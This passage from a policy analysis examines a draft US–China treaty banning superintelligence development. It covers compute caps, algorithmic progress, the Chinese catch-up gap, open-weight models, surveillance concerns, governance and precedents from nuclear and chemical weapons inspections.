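Regulators could respond by lowering the limits. The head of the technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But at Ho's rate, the limit on chips would have to fall from 16 to 1.6 after one year and to 0.16 after two, which is about the power of one expensive gaming graphics card. According to the draft, it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers, and doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

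These projections probably overstate the danger, because they come from years in which companies could train ever larger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Ho similarly cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in tiny training runs but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A cap on training would therefore slow much of the research that could weaken it, and officials might not need to police ideas so closely.

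But Ho suspects that much of the recent progress came from better data, some of it generated by other models. A developer can keep improving data under a cap, especially if it can generate that data with existing models more powerful than the cap allows.

Better chips cause a different problem by making an illegal cluster smaller and easier to conceal. A new model of chip doesn't raise the draft's limit, because the draft counts computing power instead of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, about 800,000 of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s. Seven of these Broadcom chips would exceed the draft's limit.

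Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year. This matters because the draft does little to control how people use existing models. Its authors thought in August 2025 that those models weren't good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption looks weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's own programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that AI is helping them. A treaty signed today might have to require checks on what existing models are working on as well as what companies are training, which the draft's authors admit would be more invasive.

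### If a rival keeps building

The most common objection to a ban is that a country would stop its own companies and leave the technology to a rival. The MIRI team partly agrees, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only those two countries would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years.

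The evidence from late 2026 broadly supports the six-month figure, though some sources measure the gap in performance and others in time. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, but China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap. Mozilla estimated that China's downloadable models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American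 models could increase the lag to nine months.

However, all these figures describe the gap while American companies are still advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is the gap that would exist if those companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation of American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on those models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, notes that analysts don't think this fully explains China's progress. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could still catch up by copying, but to go further they would have to make their own advances.

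They would also have to do it with less computing power. Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, so a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than a year. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chip output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of a crucial kind of memory as China could make. But a company can combine several data centres, and at Ho's rate of progress, better algorithms would make up for Horinger's disadvantage in about 14 months. If only the United States paused, it would therefore probably take more than six months, but not many years, for anybody to pass today's best models.

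Whether a rival's lead would be a disaster depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is disputed. According to the draft, nobody could, so whichever country built one would lose along with everyone else. On that view, neither side has anything to gain from cheating, and the problem is to persuade both governments of this. If a government could control such a system, its country might dominate the others, and a government that believed this would be foolish to stop unless it could verify that its rivals had stopped too. Most of the draft's inspections are meant to address that worry.

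China may also be less interested in racing to build AGI than Americans assume. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, they would give up relatively little by agreeing to a ban. However, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, has said that AGI is his goal.

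### Models that anyone can download

Many companies publish the weights, or parameters, of their models. Anyone can copy these open-weight models and run them without the company's knowledge. A government can stop a company from publishing more, but it can't get the existing copies back.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open. The draft treaty would let people keep using these models and would forbid only modifications that use more than 10²³ FLOP. Smaller modifications can still matter a great deal. The medical company in the earlier example adapted a general model to radiology with 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Anyone could use more than 20 times that amount without telling the inspectors, and removing a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests often takes much less compute.

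Non-specialists could use these models too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A ban on general AI could therefore hold the technology at roughly the level of the best open models, but not much below it. That level rises with every release, which gives supporters of a ban a reason to act early, or at least to restrict the publication of weights first.

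Even if powerful models remain in everybody's hands, a ban would stop people from building much more powerful ones, at least for a time. That is most of the benefit for someone who worries mainly about superintelligence, but very little for someone who objects to what general AI is already doing to jobs or schools.

### Surveillance and state power

The draft would give governments a register of AI chips, a list of AI researchers and authority over what scientists may study. It acknowledges that a government could abuse all three, but argues that the alternative is worse because, if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. It also notes that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and it suggests narrow powers, international oversight and transparency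 as safeguards.

This reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would see the state gaining new powers now to protect against a remote danger. The inspections are less intrusive than the Bloomington mayor feared, since they cover data centres and not what residents type into a browser. Monitoring researchers is harder to defend, because it would mean following people who had done nothing wrong.

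The treaty's governance is its weakest part for anyone who wants a democratic veto. At first its Executive Council would have two members, the United States and China, and either could block any decision. Together they could amend the treaty without any other country's consent. A country whose voters wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of chips, and it would still face action if it then tried to build superintelligence. That action could include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes, even against countries that never signed. The proposal cites Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

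Ball and Krishnan feared a world body with practically unchecked power. The draft's council would have less power than that over its own two members, since nobody could safely bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. It would still have considerable power over everyone else. Adding other countries would make the council more legitimate, but the draft keeps it small so that it can act quickly.

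### Harm to narrow research

Scher and colleagues want narrow AI to continue, and their draft explicitly encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But its limit on computing applies to every kind of model. The protein model ESM3 was just over that limit, so its developers would have needed an exception.

The technical body could grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that its head considered safe. But either member of the council could veto an exception, so a biology laboratory in Paris might lose its project because of a dispute between the United States and China. Even a university training a modest language model with 10²³ FLOP would need American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only approved techniques, which would hinder research into new ones.

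A legislature could reduce this harm by applying the limit only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video, as the European Commission does when it decides which models are general-purpose. Inspectors would then have to examine the data as well as count operations, but the draft already requires this for monitored runs.

The restrictions on chip research would be harder to narrow. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips, so banning improvements to those processes could slow progress in ordinary computing too. The authors hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, which is plausible for their restrictions on algorithms but less so for those on chips.

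### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The draft borrows heavily from weapons treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. These examples show that rival governments will let foreigners inspect sensitive sites. The draft cautions that a precedent proves only that such a mechanism is possible, not that it will work for AI.

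Nuclear inspection is the closer precedent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which, like advanced chips, are scarce and hard to make. But the computing needed for an AI model of a given ability falls every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also be copied onto a disk and is useful to businesses.

Both treaties have had serious failures. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts once predicted. These treaties could tolerate an occasional breach, but the MIRI team doesn't think an AI treaty could tolerate even one.

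It is therefore odd that their draft requires every council member to consent to a surprise inspection. China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the two countries with the most chips would be the hardest to inspect. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, a country can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. Even that rule might not help much, since no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years.

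### What one country could do alone

A country doesn't need a treaty to police its own territory. It could register every large cluster of chips, require permission for large training runs and make companies that rent out computing identify their customers. It could also stop funding research on general AI and protect employees who report violations. Most of these measures would work for a ban on development if the country had inspectors who understood the technology. The country could also stop companies from openly selling foreign models to its residents, but it couldn't reliably keep people from downloading open-weight ones.

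The effect of a ban would depend on which country adopted it. A Belgian ban on large training runs would mostly affect projects that could move elsewhere. The United States could stop several of the world's leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and has some influence over what others can build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, so withholding them matters. The Netherlands and Taiwan have similar influence through ASML and TSMC. But the MIRI team estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and export controls also encourage a rival to build its own chip industry.

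A country needs the agreement of others to inspect their data centres, track chips that leave its territory or stop a company from moving its researchers abroad. A ban on research needs a treaty even more than a ban on training does, because a method published in one country is available in all of them.

Governments could begin with steps short of a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a series of stages in which the United States and China first set up emergency hotlines and start tracking chips, then warn each other before very large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Each side would give up little by warning the other, and inspectors could test their methods in practice before anyone relied on them to enforce a ban.
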